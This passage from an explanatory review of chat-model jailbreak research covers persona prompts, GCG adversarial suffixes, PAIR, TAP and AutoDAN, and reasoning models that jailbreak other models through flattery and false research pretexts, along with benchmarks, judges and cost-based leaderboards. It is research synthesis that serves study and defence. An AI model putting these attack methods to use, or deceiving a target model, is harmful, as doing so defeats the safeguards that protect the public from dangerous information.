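On GPT-4, replacing the agreeable opening with a greeting removed most of the effect, as the first explanation predicts. The strongest attacks combined methods based on both explanations. Wei and colleagues then tried the top three attacks on 317 new requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked directly. At least one of the three worked for 96% of the requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

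Persona prompts scored zero against Claude, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Under these prompts, it refused even a harmless request. Like the November version of GPT-3.5, it seems to have learned to recognize the persona format, which didn't protect it against harmful requests disguised in a different way.

The explanation has gaps. Neither company published its training data, so Wei and colleagues could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. They checked whether answers were on topic, but not whether they were accurate. They also left open what happens inside the model, what an attacker with the weights could do, and whether longer conversations would work better. The theory is also a poor guide to which personas will succeed. Another prompt from Jailbreak Chat, which cast the model as an evil confidant, never worked on GPT-4 when a user typed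 it in. Without a separate measure of what safety training covers, it is easy to explain any success afterwards as a gap in coverage. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the second cause, hypothesizing that attacks a model resists individually may succeed in combination.

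### What researchers gained

With ChatGPT, researchers had a commercial product to attack that had a huge number of users, and OpenAI had said publicly what it was supposed to refuse. Anyone could tell whether a jailbreak had worked by reading the reply. In its paper on GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked and included a DAN-style example, as BetaNews reported.

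Writing the attacks also took no gradients and hardly any training. Most people who shared them did so once, as a hobby. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a study in which 92 people with varied backgrounds wrote jailbreaks. Researchers could start with prompts that the public had already written and ranked, as Wei and colleagues did with the most popular ones from Albert's site. Gilmer and colleagues had searched the image literature and found no attacker who needed changes to be invisible, whereas people were already jailbreaking ChatGPT when researchers began trying to explain what they had done.

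ChatGPT was difficult to study because OpenAI could change it at any time and outsiders could not see its weights. Wei and colleagues collected all their data on each model within six days to limit the effect of updates. Jailbreaks also differed from adversarial examples, which cause a model to make mistakes, because a jailbreak does the most harm when the model's answer is correct.

### Persona prompts against later models

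Persona prompts seem to have become much less effective since, although the evidence is patchy. *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (2025) reports that a related method, which hides a request inside a science-fiction story, had little effect on Claude models and appeared less effective against newer models generally. *Split Personality Training* (2026) calls DAN an older technique and contrasts it with one from 2025 that it says works on all major language models. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) still includes DAN, along with two other persona prompts from 2023, but researchers often keep old attacks for comparison.

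Attackers can still jailbreak newer models without a persona. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an attacking language model held five conversations with each of three recent models. It jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 in two of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one each. Three of the four successes came in the first round. In two of those, the attacker presented the request as graduate-level research, and in the third it claimed to be stress-testing a network. The academic pretext was much simpler than DAN 5.0, which used points and a threat of death. Five conversations per model are too few to rank the models, and the attacker refused to write some of its attacks on Gemini.

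## Automated suffix attacks and the methods that followed

People who jailbroke ChatGPT by hand worked by trial and error, and their failures proved little because a better-worded prompt might have succeeded. Researchers who tested image classifiers had a stronger method, which used gradients to search for the worst possible input. In mid-2023, two papers applied this kind of search to chat models. The first had almost no success with text. The second, published a month later, presented strings that worked for most requests and on models from several companies.

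### Text attacks too weak to test anything

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues ran two leading text attacks on three open models. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to a conversation, and an attack succeeded if a chosen toxic phrase appeared in the reply. The better attack, ARCA, builds on the word-swap estimate from *HotFlip*. When the added tokens came after the user's question, ARCA worked 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to chat but not to refuse, and 8% on Vicuna, a LLaMA model with some safety training. A few of the successes were doubtful, including one in which Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was kidding.

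Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attacks had failed because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were poor. They built test cases that they knew had a solution. They started with a text whose next word hardly ever varies, such as "Barack", which GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama". By brute force, they tried up to a million short strings in front of it until one made the model produce a token it would otherwise choose about once in a million times. They then ran each attack to see whether it could find any string with the same effect. ARCA solved 11% of the cases and the other attack 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved only 31%. Because the attacks missed so many known solutions, their failure against Vicuna could not show that the model was robust.

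Carlini and colleagues had more success with images. They attacked three newer open chat models that accept pictures as well as text, since GPT-4's image input was not yet public. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, made every model produce the chosen toxic text every time. These models convert pictures into the same kind of embeddings they use for words, so the result proved that some embeddings would defeat the safety training. Nobody knew whether any actual words would do the same, but Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would find them.

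### A measurable stand-in for harm

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, largely confirmed the conjecture. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the work, *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, credits four people. A later version of the paper adds Carlini and Nasr as authors.

A gradient attack needs a number to push up or down, and "the model produced something harmful" is not a number. There are many possible harmful answers to any request, and the attacker does not know in advance which one the model would give. Zou and colleagues used a stand-in. They measured how likely the model was to begin its answer by agreeing and restating the request, and searched for an adversarial suffix, a string added after the request, that made this opening more likely:

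choose the suffix s to minimize −log P(agreeing opening | request + s)

P, the probability of the whole opening, is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Suppose an opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Then P is 0.02 and the loss is about 3.9. If a suffix raises the last probability to 0.9, P rises to 0.18 and the loss falls to about 1.7.

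The attack targets only the opening of the answer because, as Wei and colleagues also argued, a model that has started by agreeing will probably go on to answer. The opening has to restate the request. Otherwise, the search could find a suffix that, for example, tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke, and the model would agree without giving the attacker anything useful.

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10^90 strings. Changing one token at a time still leaves 640,000 possible swaps at each step, so Zou and colleagues used the gradient to make a shortlist. The *HotFlip* estimate identifies promising replacements for each position. The attacker then runs the model on a random sample of them, keeps the one that actually lowers the loss the most, and repeats the process. They called the method Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG.

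None of this was very new, as the paper states. *AutoPrompt* had used almost the same procedure in 2020, but it chose one position in advance and tested replacements only there. GCG considered every position at once, which made a surprising difference. At making Vicuna output one exact harmful sentence, *AutoPrompt* succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%, with the same number of model runs per step. On Meta's Llama 2 chat model, the figures were 3% and 57%.

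To get a suffix that worked on many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the loss over 25 requests, adding each new one only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They also summed the loss over several models to help the suffix transfer to other models.

### Results on open and commercial models

A single suffix built on Vicuna worked on 98 of 100 requests that were not used in the search. One built on Llama 2 worked on 84%, compared with 35% for *AutoPrompt*. Building a separate suffix for each request worked only 56% of the time on Llama 2, so searching for one that worked on many requests, though harder, apparently produced stronger suffixes.

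Zou and colleagues built their suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model, then tested them with 388 new requests on commercial models whose weights they did not have. The last column counts a request as answered if any of four suffixes worked.

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
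| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM 2 success rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers checked eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied.

The attack did much worse on Claude 2 than on Claude 1, and worse on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, which could mean that safety training was improving. Zou and colleagues suspected instead that the results differed because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, since image research had already shown that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its imitator. They proposed building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the success rate rose. Claude's chat website also seemed to have a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model.

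Automated attacks sometimes still needed human help. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that still failed on GPT-3.5, and the model then answered nearly all of them. Claude 2 also complied in at least one case, after a researcher started a word game with it.

Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected the examples in the paper to stop working. They noted on the project's website that developers could often patch handwritten jailbreaks easily. Developers can block a published suffix just as easily, but anyone with an open model can run the search again and get a new one.

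Most of the suffixes look like gibberish, which makes them easier to detect. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is and rejects text that scores too high, which catches many of these suffixes and few ordinary sentences. Zou and colleagues doubted detectors in general, because attackers had beaten them in image recognition by searching for inputs that also evaded the detector. Their doubt is fair, but an attacker who has to keep the text plausible has far fewer strings to choose from.

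### Why one paper organized a field

The 2023 paper that introduced GCG claims to be the first, to its authors' knowledge, to show that automatically generated universal jailbreaks reliably transfer across many models. That is easier to defend than the claim on Gray Swan's company page *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which refers to the study as "our" paper and calls GCG the first automated attack designed to get around the safeguards of such models. The company's claim is too broad because Carlini and colleagues had already tried automated attacks on Vicuna, with little success.

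Its influence had at least as much to do with how easy it was to build on. Attackers could optimize for an answer that began by agreeing to the request. Zou and colleagues released a dataset, AdvBench, of 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful sentences. Their metric was the attack success rate, the share of requests on which the attack works. Judging whether an attack had worked was harder than it looked, and the common shortcut of searching the answer for set phrases is unreliable. The models were free to download and, unlike ChatGPT, did not change from week to week. A graduate student with suitable hardware could alter the search, run it on the same requests and models, and compare the result with the published one, much as image researchers had done for years.

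The paper also removed the old difficulty of altering a text without changing its correct label, because nothing an attacker adds to a request for bomb instructions makes it acceptable to provide them. Researchers could therefore drop the limit ε and allow any string, including nonsense. Zou and colleagues thought nobody had found their method sooner possibly because researchers were used to attacking classifiers.

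Other methods quickly followed GCG. A timeline in *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) places GCG and two other well-known automated attacks in the second half of 2023 and shows methods diversifying in the first half of 2024.

The template has also lasted longer than it should have. *AB jailbreaking*, a suffix attack, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write some of its prompts, but it still includes AdvBench among its four sets of requests and targets small, much older models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna. It reports a 93% success rate for whole sets of requests and 56% for individual prompt variants. Such results allow comparison with older papers, but they are weak evidence about the models people now use.

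### Other ways to automate the attack

Most later methods gave up gibberish, gradients or both. They fall into a few families.

- Attacker models: in PAIR, a language model writes a jailbreak and revises it according to the target's replies, and TAP explores several lines of revision as branches of a tree.
- Evolutionary search: AutoDAN starts with handwritten jailbreaks, makes many variants, and breeds new ones from the most promising.
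- Random search: the attacker makes arbitrary changes to part of a prompt and keeps those that bring the model closer to answering.
- Long contexts: the attacker fills a very long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.
- Repeated sampling: the attacker sends many slightly different versions of a request until the model answers one.

Researchers have since trained models specifically to jailbreak other models. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated to cover 2025 and 2026, describes "investigator agents" trained by reinforcement learning to write inputs that produce a chosen behavior. Some with only a billion parameters can jailbreak much larger models. Perez and colleagues had used a similar method in 2022 to train a model that questioned a chatbot with almost no refusal training.

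### Seventeen attacks under eight defenses

The inventors of each method tested it on their own choice of models, so nobody could say which method worked best. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025) compared 17 methods on nine models. The researchers wrote or collected 160 forbidden questions, ten for each of 16 categories in the usage policies of five large companies, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers.

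They then repeated the test with eight defenses, separately and all together, including a perplexity filter and Prompt-Guard, a small model from Meta that classifies prompts. The table shows average success rates for seven of the attacks.

| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | All eight defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search (LAA) | 87% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
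| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| DrAttack (harmless-looking synonyms) | 63% | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| AIM, a persona prompt from Jailbreak Chat | 62% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 2% |

The defenses almost reverse the ranking of the attacks. Random search was the most successful attack on undefended models but became useless once Prompt-Guard was running. According to Chu and colleagues, this is because random search, like AutoDAN, modifies a handwritten jailbreak, so its prompts resemble one another and a classifier can learn to spot them. PAIR, TAP and DrAttack start from only the request, and their prompts are more varied and closer to ordinary writing. The perplexity filter stopped most GCG suffixes, as expected, but had no effect on the other six attacks in the table. Chu and colleagues suggest that researchers give lower priority to methods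 that only rework known jailbreaks.

The zeros do not show that Prompt-Guard had solved the problem of persona prompts, and they warrant the same caution as the early results for image defenses. Chu and colleagues ran existing attacks, none of them designed to beat Prompt-Guard. Tramèr and colleagues had shown that defenses that stop existing attacks often fail against attacks adapted to them.

The success rates in the first column also overstate what jailbreaks add, because the models answered 42% of the questions on average when Chu and colleagues asked them plainly, with no attack. Company policies prohibit many things that models do anyway, and the models answered around nine in ten plain questions about political activities or about passing off AI output as human work. For illegal activities, the plain rate was 3% and the average attack raised it to 42%, which is a much better measure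 of what jailbreaks add. On Llama 3.1, the most resistant of the nine models, the average attack succeeded less often than asking plainly (26% against 39%), apparently because the model had learned to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues had seen the same thing in GPT-3.5. The rows for GCG and AutoDAN cover only the five models whose weights Chu and colleagues could use.

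### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and TAP need software to manage the attacker model. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver asked whether a newer reasoning model could jailbreak a target with only written instructions. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in a private draft before it answers, so it can plan an attack without the target seeing the plan.

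Hagendorff and colleagues used four such models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received a harmful request and instructions to persuade a target model to fulfill it within ten messages. The nine targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The 70 requests covered subjects such as cybercrime, drugs and weapons. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also targets, and Gemini was an attacker as well, so the judging was not independent.

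The study reports a headline success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests got a top score in at least one of 36 pairings of attacker and target. DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score with at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 on 13%. The targets varied even more. DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker a top-scoring answer on 90% of the requests, GPT-4o on 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet on under 3%. An attacker who needs a particular model to comply may therefore hardly ever succeed, even though one who can choose the weakest target will almost always get an answer.

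The attackers behaved differently. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini tended to stop once they had an answer, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes began refusing on ethical grounds. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy, or lost track of its role and started trying to prevent the jailbreak. The most common techniques were flattery, in 85% of the attackers' messages, and pretending to have an educational or research purpose, in 69%. Both were on a list of suggestions in the attackers' instructions, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond that list. The attackers were autonomous in the sense that nobody intervened during the conversation, but a person had supplied most of the ideas.

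Two controls support the claim that the conversations led to the harmful answers. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even the weakest target gave a top-scoring answer only 4% of the time. When they used DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker on a sample of the requests, only four of 900 replies got the top score. They concluded that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate, but the evidence for that is weaker because they tested only one non-reasoning attacker. DeepSeek-V3's conversations also had a higher average harm score (0.89) than those of the reasoning model Qwen3 (0.55), although DeepSeek-V3 was tested on fewer requests.

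The study also warns of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models becomes better at breaking the safeguards of earlier ones. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A test would need attackers from successive generations, and the four used here came out at about the same time. The targets are all from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current models.

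The study does establish that the attack had become very easy to carry out. GCG needs the weights of a similar model and a lot of computing, whereas this method needs two chatbots and a page of instructions. A simple defense also worked well against it. When Hagendorff and colleagues attached a fixed reminder to refuse harmful requests to every message the target received, DeepSeek-R1's 900 messages on ten of the requests drew only five top-scoring replies. They did not measure how much the reminder would interfere with ordinary use.

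It is less certain that the top-scoring answers would have helped a criminal. Hagendorff and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that the three judges' scores were broadly consistent but agreed only moderately on exact ratings (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers checked some of the answers by hand and could not rule out errors in the rest, including computer code they never ran.

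## How the attacker's goal changed, and how success is measured

Somebody who attacks an image classifier starts with a picture and its correct label, and succeeds if a small change to the picture produces a wrong label. Somebody who jailbreaks a chat model starts with a forbidden request, may type anything at all, and succeeds if a judge calls the output harmful. The judge can be a fixed rule, a person or another model. In symbols, the two goals are:

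image attack: find δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

jailbreak: find any input p such that J(r, f(p)) = 1

In the first line, as before, f is the classifier, x is the picture, y is its label, δ is the change and ε is the size limit. In the second line, f is the chat model, r is the forbidden request, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for anything else. The second line has no limit on the attacker, no correct answer, and no loss that an attacker could raise by following a gradient.

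### What the new goal leaves out

Image researchers had to limit how much an attacker could change a picture, because a large enough change also changes the correct label. As Rando and colleagues point out, replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. Jailbreaking doesn't need this limit, but the limit had also held all attackers to the same constraint. Without it, one paper may test a single sentence, another a long conversation, and a third an attacker who retrains the model. Retraining an image classifier is pointless as an attack, since anyone can make their own copy less accurate, but it makes sense for someone who wants bomb instructions and doesn't care whether the model can still do anything else. Some inputs also meet the definition of a jailbreak without revealing anything, such as a request to repeat harmful text that the user has just pasted in.

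The limit on changes to an image had also helped researchers check their experiments. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes how they could remove the limit and run the attack again. An attacker who can replace the whole image must succeed, so a failure meant the test was flawed. Attacks on chat models have no such limit to remove, and automated ones still often fail. When one does, the defense may be good or the attack may be poor, which is the problem Carlini and colleagues had with Vicuna.

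Jailbreak tests have no agreed correct answer to score against, because people disagree about what is harmful and developers forbid different things. Schwinn and colleagues point to HarmBench, a widely used set of test requests from 2024, which counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. Some developers never trained their models to withhold such text, so a low score may reflect the developer's choice instead of a weakness under attack. Combining those requests with others in one overall score hides the difference.

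Finally, an image attack raises the same loss that defines the error, whereas a jailbreak search has to use a stand-in, such as making the model begin its reply by agreeing, the objective Zou and colleagues chose. Schwinn and colleagues explain how this makes robustness harder to measure. In principle, every model has a worst case, the largest change in its output that any allowed input can cause. An attack shows that the worst case is at least as bad as what the attacker found, and a mathematical proof can show that it is no worse than a certain level. Researchers could work on bringing these two bounds closer together for small image classifiers, but for chat models, proofs are mostly out of reach and automated attacks are weak enough that people still find better ones by hand.

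### From refusal phrases to scores for usefulness

The first judges were simple programs. In early tests with AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released, a program searched each reply for set refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if it found none. This method can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, warns its data labelers about both errors. A reply may begin with "Sorry" and then give the instructions anyway, or begin with "Sure, here's how" and never provide anything harmful.

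HarmBench and another 2024 benchmark, JailbreakBench, used a language model to decide whether an attack had succeeded, since a model can assess the whole reply. This became the usual method, but it is circular, because researchers who cannot define harm are relying on a model to recognize it. Rando and colleagues list several practical faults. Many judges still count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. An attacker can sometimes fool the judge as well as the target. And a defense that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score, because it blocks the replies the judge would flag, and the judge also misses the harmful replies that get through. Schwinn and colleagues add that many judges are commercial models whose owners may change them, so the same experiment can give a different result a few months later.

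*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) introduced a test that measures more than whether a model refuses. The test requests specific harmful information, and an automatic judge scores how useful each reply is to someone who wanted that information. The judge's scores matched human ratings more closely than those of earlier judges, which had considerably overstated how well jailbreaks worked. The success rates of nearly 100% in many papers are therefore doubtful.

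Stricter judges can undercount successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI's judge scores whether a reply complies, whether it is relevant, and how much of a list of harmful details written for that request it includes. A reply counts as a success only if all three scores are high enough. Five of the organization's staff labeled 600 replies by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 89.0%. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. As a result, it counted 196 successes, compared with 246 in the staff's labels.

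The human labels were not perfect either. Two people who labeled the same replies agreed well (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the judge and the first labeler disagreed on 84 replies, and when reviewers rechecked those without seeing either verdict, they agreed with the judge on 18. None of the labelers specialized in weapons, and they checked whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was true.

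### Harmful answers that are wrong

Hardly anybody can safely check whether a recipe for a nerve agent works. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using questions that have known answers and making models refuse them. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biology and 1,000 grade-school math problems, and trained or instructed Meta's Llama 3.1 models to decline the whole subject. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The tax is the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

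jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Normal accuracy is the model's accuracy before it was trained to refuse. Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals under a weak attack do not inflate the jailbreak tax.

The middle-sized Llama model normally solved 94% of the math problems. When jailbroken with PAIR, it solved only about 8%, a relative drop, or "tax", of 91%. The highest tax in the study was 92%. Some of the loss might come from questions that PAIR's attacker model garbled while rewriting them, although Nikolić and colleagues also tried telling it to leave the question unchanged. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, including one that simply cancelled the instruction to refuse. The models had therefore evidently kept the ability to solve the problems, and certain jailbreaks interfered with it.

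To test refusals that a developer had trained into a model, Nikolić and colleagues also reworded math problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking until Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to solve them. As a control, they rewrote the same problems about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those the model could solve in that form. PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Across the whole study, an attack's success rate was a poor guide to how much accuracy the model lost. Ranking attacks by success rate alone could therefore put one that produces useless answers at the top.

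The accuracy that models lose when jailbroken no longer looks like a lasting partial protection, because the loss seems to shrink as models become more capable. Earlier tests had found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, most of them about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with the most time to think, lost 7.7%. The strongest attack reduced Opus's accuracy by only 2%. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed more reasoning than on questions of fact.

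Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic and tested only its models, though a developer has little to gain from finding that jailbroken answers are good. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result. A determined attacker might do the same, but this also makes the tax look smaller. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from building a working weapon. In a preliminary experiment on a task that required the model to act in several steps, the average loss was 40%, so the tax may persist on longer tasks.

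### How many tries a success took

An image classifier normally gives the same label each time it sees the same picture, and researchers count the picture as lost if any allowed change works. A chat model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. If a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

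If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 10% for ten tries, 63% for a hundred and 95% for 300. Two papers could therefore accurately report success rates of 1% and 95% for the same attack on the same model if they allowed different numbers of tries. Zou and colleagues' highest rates on commercial models and Hagendorff and colleagues' headline rate both count a request as answered if any of several attempts worked.

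In practice, repeated attempts are not fully independent. A model may refuse one request every time and answer another half the time, so the average success rate is wrong for both. A company may also close the account of someone who asks 300 times how to make a nerve agent. Still, a low success rate per attempt offers little protection if the attacker can easily keep trying and can recognize a good answer. Recognizing a good answer is harder for an amateur, especially when some of the answers are wrong.

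### Recipes, hours and dollars

A serious project would also need many answers. If each try has a 1% chance of working, getting 20 answers takes 2,000 tries on average. With a method that works three times out of four, it takes about 27. This is why researchers study universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that reliably gets harmful and accurate information out of a model over many exchanges, so a single toxic reply would not qualify.

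UK AISI is a government body that tests new models for most of the leading developers, and one of its measures is how long its experts need to find such a recipe. Davies reports that for some models the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though the testers still broke every system they tried. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Scores on capability tests accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, so Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. The time needed depends on who is attacking, which makes it hard to compare between teams. Within one team, the increase probably understates the improvement, because later models faced more experienced testers.

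FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, uses money instead. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that combines them into complete attacks. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester against the flagship models of four companies. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. They tried the attacks that passed on all 72 requests for the domain, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least three quarters of them.

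| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The tester's experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of those the tester chose. The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are useful for comparing models but not for estimating what a beginner would pay.

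The zeros do not show that no combination works. If a share p of all possible combinations worked, the chance of missing every one of them in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the experiment cannot rule out rates up to roughly that level. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million would be 300,000 working jailbreaks, though the true number may well be zero. The $14,200 comes from the same calculation and is a lower bound on the average cost of a search. If universal jailbreaks existed at the highest rate the data allow, a lucky attacker could find one much sooner.

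Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target's replies, because running such searches at this scale would have cost too much. Those methods tend to do best against well-defended models, and UK AISI did get past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards in its own tests. A model that passes FAR.AI's standard may therefore still be insecure, which is why FAR.AI calls the standard a minimum. A model that fails it can be broken with known techniques that competitors already defend against.

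The judge missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only 67%, too low to count as universal. The misses may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. They cannot be the whole explanation, because ten expert-chosen attacks did reach the threshold in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3.

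People also tend to leave out the thresholds when they repeat results. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. According to the full report, $58 buys an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and no attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

Other measures fix some of these problems and create new ones. The *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry consortium, first grades a system without any attack and then reports how far the grade drops under well-known jailbreaks. This excludes requests the model would have answered anyway, which inflated Chu and colleagues' figures, but a model that answers everything from the start would show no drop. In FAR.AI's ranking, a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would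 come first. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks together with how often their safeguards block harmless prompts. It says there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies.

### Whether the field can measure progress

Rando and colleagues conclude that research on attacking and defending language models has become harder. The problems are harder to define because neither harm nor the attacker has clear limits. They are harder to solve because nobody can search reliably for the worst input or train against it. They are harder to evaluate because the judges are unreliable and companies change their models without notice. The researchers warn that the next ten years may also produce little, since the much simpler image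 problem remained largely unsolved after ten years.

Rando and colleagues discuss four more optimistic views. One holds that the difficulty is a good sign, because researchers have finally dropped artificial limits and taken on the real problem. This is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for in 2018. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even when nobody can define it precisely, but they doubt that a field that cannot solve small, well-defined problems will solve large, vague ones.

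An attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers afterwards, so there may be no single output for a chat model to avoid. This weakens the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks. That argument assumes that a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier has to keep labeling pictures of guacamole as guacamole.

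The remaining two views are that layers of safeguards may reduce the risk enough without solving the underlying problem, and that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that outsiders cannot properly test layered and secret defenses. They also see progress mainly against the average attack rather than the worst one. Their paper appeared at a leading conference in 2026, but Schwinn and colleagues cited a version of it in early 2025, before most of the evidence on these two points existed.

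That evidence partly supports the optimists. The two models that resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks come from companies that had spent more than a year building layered defenses, and the rise from ten minutes to seven hours at UK AISI is practical progress. The title of Rando and colleagues' paper, which says the field is making no progress at all, is therefore too strong. The distinction they draw is better supported. FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance, as in the tests that many image defenses passed before somebody designed an attack for them. UK AISI's experts did adapt their attacks, and they always got through in the end.

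Schwinn and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis and propose studying smaller problems. Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use a slur, which a program can check by searching for the word, and leave broader questions of harm to other studies. They could also train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a hidden trigger. If an attack then failed to extract the key, they would know that the attack had missed a working input, because the trigger is one. Carlini and colleagues used the same idea in 2023 when they tested text attacks on cases they had already solved by brute force. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend that academics work on open models that do not change, use shared leaderboards, and focus less on breaking the newest commercial system.

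They acknowledge the main objection, that real attackers face filters, account monitoring and other safeguards that a simplified test leaves out. People also found some weaknesses only by experimenting with real systems. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense at one time jailbroke most leading models, and no automated search had found this. Language models also allow defenses that image classifiers did not, since a filter can detect a harmful answer from its text, whereas the label "guacamole" looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

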